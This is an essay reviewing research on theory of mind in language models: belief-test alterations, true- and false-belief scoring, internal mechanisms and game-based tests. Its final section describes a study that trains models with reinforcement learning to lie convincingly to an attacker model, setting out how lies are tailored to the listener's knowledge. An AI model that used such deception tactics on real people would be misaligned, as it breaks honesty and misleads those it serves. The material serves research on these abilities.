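In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. One test was a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at a probability of 99%. After the story had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. Kosinski concluded that the best models performed like nine-year-old children.

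Kosinski's later version of the study used forty new tasks so that the model could not have memorised them. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details in Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. Half of the changes were to the popcorn story, and the rest were to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

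| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her about the popcorn | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
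| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the first one | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the first one | 99% |

Even smaller changes could alter GPT-3.5's answers. In the transparent-bag story, it correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", but adding an extra space before one sentence changed its answer to "chocolate".

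Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply, and a score of 99% would be misleading. He also rejects Kosinski's view that we must either grant that the model has theory of mind or give up the tests we use on children. A test can be valid for people because we have some idea of how people solve it, while a machine might pass it in another way.

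Shapira and colleagues tested this criticism in a larger experiment. Kosinski's 2023 stories all involved false beliefs, so a model could pass by always giving the answer that contradicts reality. The researchers added true-belief versions, in which the container's label is correct, and up to four of Ullman's alterations per story, making 183 questions in all. Models did worse on the altered stories, and the researchers concluded that they relied on shallow shortcuts, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching him. Across six kinds of task, the best of 15 models sometimes did no better than a rule that always picks the most common answer.

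Writing altered stories by hand is slow, and once they are public, the next models may train on them. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) automated the work with ExploreToM, a program that uses A\* search to find stories that are hard for a model. A\* always extends the most promising partial solution first, in this case an unfinished story. Models score low on these stories partly because the search looks for ones they get wrong. Researchers can, however, generate a fresh set whenever a new model appears. The paper attributes many of the failures to poor state tracking, meaning that the models lost track of where things were before they had to reason about beliefs.

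### Humans fail some of them too

Ullman assumed that his changes would be trivial for anyone with theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly. Because people fail these stories too, a model's failure on one of them doesn't show that it lacks theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues note that several of the changes also test physical knowledge, such as what someone can see through glass.

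Models have also improved. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, published in January 2026, tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Its authors wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, in case the models had seen the originals in training, and asked two questions about each. Anthropic's Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions with reasoning on, and half of the available marks overall with it off. The authors think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, rather than giving them a new ability.

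Almost all the remaining failures involved two changes. Every model scored zero when an object was *on* a container instead of in it, and only OpenAI's GPT-5 reached half marks when the containers were transparent. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it called the story "a classic false belief task". The expected answer is the suitcase, since Adu would see the flower when he came in.

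This looks like a model following a familiar script, but "where will Adu look?" can also mean where he will head before he has seen anything. In that case, the chest is a reasonable answer. People fail some of these items too, so a researcher would need to know how people answer this one before counting it against a model.

### When only half the score improves

A model that always assumes people are wrong will do very well on false-belief questions. Strachan and colleagues came across this in their faux pas test. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. In all these stories, the correct answer is that the speaker didn't know. Meta's LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score in all but one run and beat the human participants, but follow-up tests suggested that it was simply inclined to say that people don't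 know things.

True-belief questions expose this habit. Suppose a model ignores what the character saw and names the object's original location with probability *p*. On a test with two possible answers, its accuracy is *p* on false-belief questions and 1 − *p* on true-belief questions. The two always add up to 1, so a simple measure of how much the model's answers depend on what the character saw is

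$$S = F + T - 1$$

where *F* is accuracy on false-belief questions and *T* is accuracy on true-belief questions. A model that ignores what the character saw gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints another team's scores on a paraphrased version of ToMi. It gives the two accuracies separately, so we can calculate *S*. "Effort" is a setting for how long OpenAI's models reason before answering.

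| Model | False belief | True belief | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 0.19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 0.29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 0.28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 0.36 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 0.37 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's false-belief accuracy rose by 37 points, from mediocre to almost perfect, but its true-belief accuracy fell by the same amount and *S* did not change. A researcher who measured only false-belief accuracy would report a large improvement in theory of mind. More effort did help o1, whose true-belief accuracy rose by 12 points while its false-belief accuracy barely changed.

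The same scores show other problems with interpreting gains. Every model scored between 93% and 100% on BigToM, which left little room for improvement. On FANToM's strictest measure, which requires a model to get every question in a set right, scores ranged from 0% to 44%. Such a measure can exaggerate small changes. If a set had ten questions and errors were independent, a model that got 90% of questions right would get every question right in 35% of sets, and one that got 95% right would do so in 60%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do much better.

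Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, traced part of the imbalance to one word. They tested 17 open-weight models on 12 stories with 16 versions each (192 in total). The versions varied in whether the character saw the object move, which location the story mentioned first and which last, and whether the final sentence named a mental state ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or an action ("John goes to get the wine from the...").

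The word "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories but lowered it on true-belief ones. For the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data are public, false-belief accuracy rose from 54% to 94%, true-belief accuracy fell from 90% to 19%, and *S* fell from 0.44 to 0.13. The researchers had checked that the stories were not in OLMo 2's training data, so memorising these items can't explain the result.

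Their explanation is that people tend to say "Alex thinks" when they doubt that Alex is right, and "Alex knows" when they agree with him. A model that learns this pattern will treat "thinks" as a hint that the belief is false. Humans show a similar effect and also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, but the imbalance is much larger in models.

Larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", while training them to reason increased it. The result for reasoning training seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models are more robust. This may be because Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each location as the next word, without letting it write a chain of thought first. But o3-mini's results suggest that letting a model reason does not always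 fix the imbalance.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

All the tests so far involve answering questions about other people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a partner. They argue that we can't assume a language model that can predict an opponent's next move will use the prediction, as we usually assume a person would.

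Their clearest example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays the same move, such as rock, in all 100 rounds. They measured literal theory of mind by how often the model predicted the opponent's move, and functional theory of mind by its *regret*, the number of points it lost by not playing perfectly:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{100} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the model's score in round *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>*\* is what the best possible player would have scored. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best player wins every round and a random player averages 0, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round.

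The largest LLaMA-2 model predicted its opponent's move 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, close to that of random play. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08. Even when the researchers gave a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.24 per round.

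A small version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had the opposite problem. Its regret was only 0.07, but it correctly predicted its opponent's move just 64% of the time, so it played better than its predictions would have allowed. Its regret rose to 0.91 when the opponent reacted to its moves instead of repeating the same move.

These results are already dated. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and human volunteers play a relabelled version of rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 scored higher than the humans against every program. As the programs reasoned further ahead, the humans' scores fell slightly while GPT-5's rose. GPT-5 can clearly adapt to a partner in a simple game.

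The researchers also used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played 150 rounds as the employee, against a program that tried to anticipate their choices. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shirked nearly every time, which made it easy to exploit. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before choosing, its payoff rose by half and reached the human level. This improvement required no training, so the model may already have part of the ability it seemed to lack but not use it unless told to.

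A higher payoff doesn't always come from a better model of the opponent. The same instruction raised the payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by more than half, yet its predictions of the employer were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more. Gemini may have gained mainly by becoming harder to predict, as a child in the hiding game could by pointing at random.

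### Decrypto, a test with a partner and an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a board game into an interactive test. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a hint for each digit's keyword. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, each try to guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but after a few turns she may notice that the hints for digit 3 all relate to storms.

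Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns, and lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't, which depends on what each of them knows, but she never has to lie. The game needs no arithmetic, spatial reasoning or object tracking, so a failure is more likely to reflect poor theory of mind than a failure on a ToMi story is.

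The researchers also built classic psychology tests into the game. In one, they asked the model playing Eve to guess the keywords, then revealed them and asked what a second eavesdropper would have guessed before the reveal. Most models realised that the second eavesdropper would not have known the answer, but they repeated their own earlier guess at most 10% of the time. This version is very strict, because a model could understand that the second eavesdropper didn't know the answer and still fail to reproduce its own wrong guess.

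In the other, more informative test, the researchers asked the model playing Alice what Eve would guess. Eve intercepted the code about 52% of the time, but nearly all the models predicted that she would do so on almost every turn, including the first, when she has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. Reminding them that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. Only Llama 3.1-70B, an older model, avoided this mistake, while newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 made it.

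Decrypto also provides early evidence on whether success on stories carries over to interaction. Training on ExploreToM's stories raises scores on well-known benchmarks by up to 29 points. Lupu and colleagues had a small Llama model trained this way play Eve in replays of ten games between human teams. It intercepted 4.0 codes on average, compared with 6.3 without the training. Ten games are too few to show that the training did harm, and the human teams won about equally often against both versions. But there is no sign of a benefit close to the size of the benchmark gains.

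### What a training study needs to control for

True-belief questions are especially important after deception training, because a model rewarded for other players' mistakes may come to expect that people are mistaken. Its false-belief score would then go up even if it had become no better at working out what anyone knows. Researchers have separated the two kinds of question since at least *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), and evaluations should report both. The model should get credit only if it answers both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly.

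Zaitchik's false-photograph stories are also a useful check. If scores on these rise as much as false-belief scores, the model has probably become better at tracking outdated information in general. This is plausible because *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports similar internal processing for false photographs and false beliefs.

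Altered stories should be new, and researchers should also test them on people and drop any on which people disagree. Asking a factual question first would make failures easier to interpret. For example, researchers can ask what John sees when he walks in before asking where he thinks the cat is. If the model answers that he can't see a cat in a glass box, it has made a mistake about glass rather than about belief.

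Even a test that was not in the model's training data may share a format with it. A model trained to bluff in conversation may score higher on a benchmark made of conversations just because the format is familiar. Mixing stories, dialogues and games makes this less likely, as does varying the wording so that "thinks" appears in only half of the questions.

GPT-4.1's improvement in the inspection game shows why the untrained model should also take the tests with an instruction to consider what each person knows. Deception training might also make a model more willing to commit to an answer. In the faux pas test, GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't be sure whether Lisa knew about the curtains. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it got every question right. A model that only became less cautious would therefore score much higher on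 the original question without understanding Lisa any better.

An interactive test should record the model's predictions as well as its score, because either can improve without the other. The partners should follow different strategies that the researchers know in advance, so that they can calculate the best reply to each. Some partners should be honest and cooperative, because a model that has learned to treat everyone as a target for deception might do well against rivals but badly with someone who is trying to help it.

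## How language models solve false-belief tasks internally

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it handles false beliefs in the same way as false photographs, but with open-weight models they can also read and change the internal values while the model runs. Their results suggest that models answer simple false-belief questions largely with internal mechanisms that they also use for photographs and computer code. If so, a model could get better at these questions through practice that has nothing to do with people.

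### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. A series of layers updates these numbers in turn. Within the layers, small components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head compares a *query* from the current token, roughly a description of what to look for, with a *key* from every earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys match best. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,920 heads. Its answer comes from the numbers at the last token of the prompt, so any information it needs from a story must reach that token.

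Activation patching tests what a component contributes to a model's answer. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) counts it among the foundational techniques in this field. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save one attention head's output from the first run, and substitute it for that head's output in the second. They alter nothing else, so any change in the answer comes from that head. They measure the change in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit by 1 multiplies its odds over another answer by about 2.7.

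### A belief, a photograph and a Python list

Sahin and colleagues used this method on stories such as one in which Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and its owner later moves it to Juniper Lane. The photograph version asks where a picture shows the truck, and the code version asks for an item in list `b` after the program has changed list `a`.

| Version | Keeps the old value | Has the new value |
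|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice sees the truck move |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs it after it moves |
| Code | `b = a.copy()` | `b = a` |

In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list, which stays the same when `a` changes. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so the change shows up in `b` too.

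A head that affects the answer might carry the answer itself or the information that Alice's belief is out of date. To tell these apart, the researchers paired prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. In the first, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice doesn't see it move. In the second, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she does. She will look on Elm Avenue in both. Copying a head that carries "Elm Avenue" from the first prompt into the second changes nothing. Copying one that carries "out of date" should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second prompt, Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer in both. The researchers identified the heads that carry the answer with other pairs, which swapped the streets but kept Alice's belief outdated in both prompts or current in both.

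### Detecting a difference and fetching the answer

The heads that respond to outdated beliefs, which the researchers call divergence heads, are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that fetch the answer are mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups shared only five heads in the belief task. When a pair of prompts differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the separate experiments, with a correlation of 0.98. Google's Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same pattern.

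The researchers then compared the divergence heads across the three versions by correlating the effects of all 1,920 heads. The correlation was 0.90 between the belief and code versions, 0.85 between photograph and code, and 0.76 between belief and photograph. Only 49 heads had a statistically significant effect in the belief version, so a few strong heads largely determine these figures. The correlations also don't establish that a head carries the same signal in each version.

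A steering experiment tested that directly. The researchers picked 22 heads that mattered for outdated beliefs and measured the average difference in their outputs between outdated and current cases. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs on new types of question, to make an outdated belief look current or a current one look outdated. On belief questions, the signal from photographs shifted the model towards the other answer by 23.2 logits more than a random signal of the same size. This margin was 20.9 logits for the signal from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from code. The photograph signal had the largest effect even though the researchers had estimated the belief signal from the same prompts they tested it on, which gave it an advantage.

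The signal derived from photographs redirected belief answers so strongly that it is very unlikely to be specific to minds. But the transfer was uneven. This table shows each signal's effect as a percentage of the effect of the signal from the same type of question.

| Source of the signal | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
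| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

These figures suggest that the three tasks share a component but that each also uses something particular to it. If all three used an identical signal, the figures should all be near 100%. The figures for code may also be low because the researchers selected the heads for their effect on beliefs.

In the stories, the outdated location is always mentioned first, so the divergence heads might simply have been signalling "first location". The researchers checked this with the Python programs by matching the position of the answer within each pair of programs. Patching the heads still had 89% to 99% of its usual effect.

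The divergence signal influences the answer partly by changing what the later heads attend to. On false-belief questions, those heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting the typical difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief prompts just before these layers made the heads attend more to the current location, but accuracy only fell from 97% to 94%. So either the signal must also affect the answer by other routes, or other information must help to preserve the answer. The opposite change on true-belief questions had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 93% to 64%.

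### The lookback account

An earlier explanation, from *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), concerns how a model keeps track of who did what. The study mainly used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. At each drink's token, it stores the labels of the character and object that go with it. At the question, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these two steps a lookback. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a label beside the stored information and another where the information will be used, and an attention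 head matches the two.

Patching provided evidence for this. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. When the researchers copied the signal at the last token from this story into the original, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model output "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but it makes sense if the copied signal meant "first drink". When they copied the signal after layer 56, the model output "tea", because the signal by then contained the word itself.

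If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback brings information about Carla into the model's processing of a question about Bob. The researchers could not determine exactly what this information is.

The two accounts are compatible. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model should use the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so both mechanisms exist in the same model. The connection is still a hypothesis, because in the main lookback experiments a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so the model doesn't have to choose between an old value and a new one.

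Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar separation. They gave models sentences saying that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. One internal component held a colour, and changing it affected answers about both Anna's belief and reality. Another component, at the question, selected which colour to report. Changing this second component switched the answer between the believed and the real colour in every test.

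*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that models use a shared selector for beliefs, fiction, hypothetical situations and the past. But they showed this in models with about three billion parameters, and their other paper found that models of that size could not reliably work out a belief from what a character had seen. The result therefore applies to beliefs that the text states outright.

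### Why non-social practice might raise scores

If false-belief answers depend on a general ability to track what is where and which version is current, any training that improves this ability could raise false-belief scores. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent for part of this argument. The task was to read what seven boxes contained and name the contents of one. Llama-7B got 66% right. Two versions trained further only on arithmetic got 82%, while a version trained on people's conversations with a chatbot got 67%. The attention heads that performed the task in the original model could on their own achieve 88% or 89% of the arithmetic models' performance, so arithmetic training had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar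 benefit from training on code.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between this kind of tracking and theory of mind by switching off parts of a model. They found units that responded differently to stories about minds than to control stories. Switching these units off hurt object tracking about as much as it hurt theory of mind. It also made models worse at understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words, which the researchers interpret as evidence of shared social mechanisms. The results could reflect both tracking and shared social mechanisms if understanding stories and understanding speakers each require some tracking.

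*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found that switching off units selected with arithmetic problems lowered false-belief scores more than switching off units selected with false-belief stories. This result deserves little weight. Switching off the least responsive units sometimes did more damage than switching off the most responsive ones, so the method may not have located the right units for either task.

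None of these experiments trained a model on arithmetic and then measured its false-belief score. Reasoning models are a rough substitute, since their extra training relies heavily on mathematics and code, but the evidence from them is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench, a broad set of theory-of-mind questions, but worse in every comparison on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On the harder Hi-ToM questions, DeepSeek R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The researchers attribute this to excessive reasoning, but they also capped most responses at 2,048 tokens, about the same length, so some of the errors may be answers the model had no room to finish.

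Deception training could improve a model's general ability to keep track of information as a side effect. When Ruth falsely tells Ben that the key is in the middle drawer, she has to keep the claimed location separate from the real one for the rest of the game. A model that practises this may get better at false-belief stories without getting any better at working out what Ben has seen. In that case, practice with code or puzzles might raise its score just as much.

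False-photograph and Python questions would help to reveal a mainly non-social gain, because scores on them should rise too. In the arithmetic study, Prakash and colleagues copied signals from the trained models into the original to find out which step had improved. Researchers could also do this with the divergence heads of a model trained to deceive. If copying their outputs into the untrained model reproduced most of the gain on both belief and photograph questions, the gain would be mainly non-social.

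### Where a social step could remain

Sahin and colleagues say that their results leave room for further computations specific to beliefs. These would most likely occur in the step before the divergence signal, when the model computes what a character knows. They patched heads only at the last token, so they could not locate anything the model did while processing the story, such as registering that Alice was out of sight. Photographs and Python lists have no close equivalent of this step because they don't see anything.

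Models use information about who saw what. Steele and colleagues told models that two people had painted a cup different colours and that Carol saw only one of them do it. Swapping which painter she saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. Deception training might improve this step, since a deceiver has to infer what an opponent has noticed. But the models in these experiments are told who saw what, so the experiments would be a poor test of whether training had improved that inference.

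The stories are also very simple. Sahin and colleagues used three scenarios, each with one change and two possible answers. With only two answers, a signal that means "use the old value" is hard to distinguish from a general push towards the other answer. A story in which Alice and Bob hold different outdated beliefs would require the model to track who believes what. The steering was also done only in Qwen.

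Some questions about nested beliefs are harder still. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if four people together watch a cake being moved, that one event settles what each thinks the others think. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM required a different event for each layer of belief. On new questions that all required this, four leading models averaged 73.5% at first order and 20.0% at fourth order when asked directly. People also did badly, although they could not reread the stories.

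The researchers then had the models write down only who saw each event and who knew about it, and used an ordinary program to look up the answer. This raised accuracy over strong prompting methods by 22 percentage points on fourth-order questions and 38.5 on fifth-order ones. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the lookup, which a program with no understanding of minds could do better.

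## Training a model to fool an attacker

Xiao and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether deception training improves theory of mind. In most false-belief stories, a model can read who saw what. They instead designed a conversation in which a model has to find out for itself what someone else knows, and they rewarded some models only for deceiving the other party. Those models became better at estimating what the other party knew. But they may have learned to ask about it rather than infer it, and the study had no comparison group of models that did the same task honestly.

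### The Diana task

Diana works on the Escalation team, in the Support department of a company's Operations division. One model, the defender, has this information. Another, the attacker, has to find it out and may start with part of it, such as the division. Both have a chart of the whole company. There are three divisions, each with three departments of three teams, so Diana could be on any of 27 teams.

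The defender wins only if the attacker ends the game accepting a false answer as correct, so a refusal would protect Diana's privacy but wouldn't win. The false answer has to agree with the information the attacker already has, and the defender isn't told what that information is.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the attacker, following written instructions. It starts with a trust score of 5 and revises the score during the conversation. It lowers the score for evasive answers, and lowers it more for answers that contradict information it already has. It may check the defender by asking questions it already has the answers to. If the score reaches zero, the attacker declares that it has detected the defender and ends the conversation. It can also end the conversation by declaring success. Each conversation is limited to 15 turns.

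Before each reply, the defender writes private notes on what it thinks the attacker believes, how much the attacker trusts it and what it plans to do. The researchers use these notes to measure theory of mind.

In one failed defence, the attacker knew that a woman called Olivia worked in the AppliedSci department, but the defender said she was in CoreAI. The attacker's trust fell to 1, and it replied that it had been "under a different impression". The defender failed to infer from this reply that the attacker doubted it, and wrote in its next notes that the attacker now knew Olivia was in CoreAI. It then added a false team to the false department, and the attacker ended the conversation.

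The study has 300 scenarios, 225 for training and 75 for testing. Each company comes in three versions. The attacker is given no information in the first, the division in the second, and both the division and the department in the third. The researchers call a scenario hard if the attacker is given any information, because it can then catch a lie.

### What earns the rewards

The fooling reward is 1 if the attacker declares success with a wrong answer and has learned nothing true that it did not know before. Otherwise it is 0. This rule makes the right lie depend on the attacker's knowledge:

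| What the attacker knows | What the defender should say |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Diana is in a different division |
| Operations | She is in Operations, but in the Logistics department |
| Operations and Support | She is in Support, but on a different team |

If the attacker knows about Operations, a defender that names another division contradicts what the attacker knows. If the attacker knows nothing, naming Operations gives away a true fact and forfeits the reward. A defender that always tells the same kind of lie can therefore expect to win only about a third of the time. Tying the reward to the listener's beliefs is a strength of the design, since many games that reward deception don't do this.

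The belief reward is 1 if the defender correctly estimated what the attacker knew at the start. Another language model infers this estimate from the defender's notes and the conversation, then compares it with the truth. The two rewards do not overlap directly, because the belief reward does not depend on whether the lie worked and the judge of the fooling reward has no access to the notes.

### What the training achieved

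The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, three times under each condition and averaged the results. Belief accuracy in this table is the share of conversations in which the defender correctly estimated the attacker's prior knowledge.

| Training | Belief accuracy | Attackers fooled, all scenarios | Attackers fooled, hard scenarios | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
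| None | 36.0% | 36.0% | 13.2% | 3.1 |
| Imitating successful deceptions | 33.8% | 35.6% | 12.5% | 3.1 |
| Fooling reward | 49.0% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 4.0 |
| Belief reward | 53.3% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 4.7 |
| Both rewards | 58.7% | 51.3% | 42.4% | 4.6 |

The fooling reward raised belief accuracy by 13 points, although it gave no credit for accurate beliefs. The standard deviation between runs was between one and three points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is given as "13% to 35%" in the paper's introduction, which does not match the paper's tables. Those figures are close to the fooling rates on hard scenarios, 13.2% and 34.4%.

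Training made a fairly small model perform about as well as much larger ones. With the same prompt and no special training, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a belief accuracy of 48.9% and fooled the attacker in 34.4% of hard scenarios. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were 49.8% and 26.7%.

The result also held for a second model, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. Its belief accuracy rose from 42.0% to 60.7% with the fooling reward and to 72.0% with the belief reward. Its fooling rate on hard scenarios rose from 11.5% to 57.3% with the fooling reward and to 62.5% with the belief reward. Training was less stable than with Qwen, and the researchers had to add a reward for short replies and withhold all reward when the output broke the required format. Some of Ministral's gain may therefore come from better-formatted notes.

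The belief reward made models much better deceivers, which is good evidence that whatever it taught them is useful for deception. Xiao and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.92 between belief accuracy and fooling the attacker on hard scenarios, across six defenders and four kinds of attacker. That correlation adds less evidence than its size suggests, because the untrained model did badly on both measures and the trained ones improved on both. The same pattern would appear if training had taught them any single habit that helps with both, such as asking questions early.

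### The score for writing nothing

A defender could match the untrained model's score of 36.0% without any theory of mind. The judge records what the defender wrote in its notes about the attacker's knowledge of each level of the chart, and leaves a level blank if the defender wrote nothing about it. A blank is correct whenever the attacker knows nothing about that level. The published fooling rates imply that 48 of the 75 test scenarios were hard, so the attacker knew nothing in the other 27. A defender that never wrote about the attacker's prior knowledge would be right in those 27, or 36% of the test.

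This means that the untrained model's score is no evidence that it could tell what an attacker knew, though the model didn't necessarily leave everything blank.

The trained models clearly passed this mark. Even if the model trained with the fooling reward got all 27 easy scenarios right, it needed to get at least 20% of the hard ones right to reach 49.0% overall. The same calculation gives at least 27% for the model trained with the belief reward and at least 35% for the model trained with both. These models could identify some of what some attackers knew, though their accuracy on hard scenarios could be well below their overall scores.

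Xiao and colleagues also measured belief accuracy turn by turn, comparing the notes with what the attacker believed at that moment. This score rose from 49.3% to 62.4% with the fooling reward. However, a defender whose lies succeed will score higher even if its inferences are no better. Once the attacker has accepted that Diana works in Logistics, for example, the defender can describe that belief correctly by repeating its own lie. The researchers treat this measure as a loose upper bound.

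### Why imitation taught nothing

The researchers let the model play, kept the conversations in which it fooled the attacker, and trained it to imitate them with supervised fine-tuning. Belief accuracy and fooling rates did not measurably change.

The likely reason is the kind of successful lies the model was trained to imitate. In the test, about three quarters of the untrained model's successful lies were told to attackers that knew nothing. If the training examples were similar, most of them showed a defender confidently naming a wrong division, which works only on an uninformed attacker.

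Reinforcement learning handled the same mixture differently. The model played each scenario eight times, and the algorithm compared the reward of each conversation with the average of the eight:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for conversation *i*. A positive *A<sub>i</sub>* makes the outputs in that conversation more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If seven of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an *A<sub>i</sub>* of ⅛. If only one succeeds, its *A<sub>i</sub>* is ⅞, so that lie has seven times as much influence on the model. If all eight succeed, every *A<sub>i</sub>* is zero and the model learns nothing from the scenario. When only some attempts succeed, the failures have a negative *A<sub>i</sub>*, so the model also learns to avoid lies that get it caught.

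The improvement in the main result came from practice in which the model's own lies could fail, against attackers with different information, since exposure to good deception was not enough.

### The case for the fooling reward

In the main experiment, the belief reward raised belief accuracy slightly more than the fooling reward did. Two other results are more favourable to deception training.

The defender's prompt contained advice on strategy. It told the model to find out what the attacker knew before attempting a lie, and suggested asking. When the researchers removed all such hints and trained new models, the fooling reward did much better than the belief reward:

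| Training without hints | Belief accuracy | Attackers fooled, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Belief reward | 29.3% | 34.7% |
| Fooling reward | 39.3% | 42.7% |

If practice in deception pushes a model to work out what others know, it should do so even when nobody has told the model that this is useful. The table seems to show this. The belief reward, which was given for the estimate itself, produced a gain of only three points.

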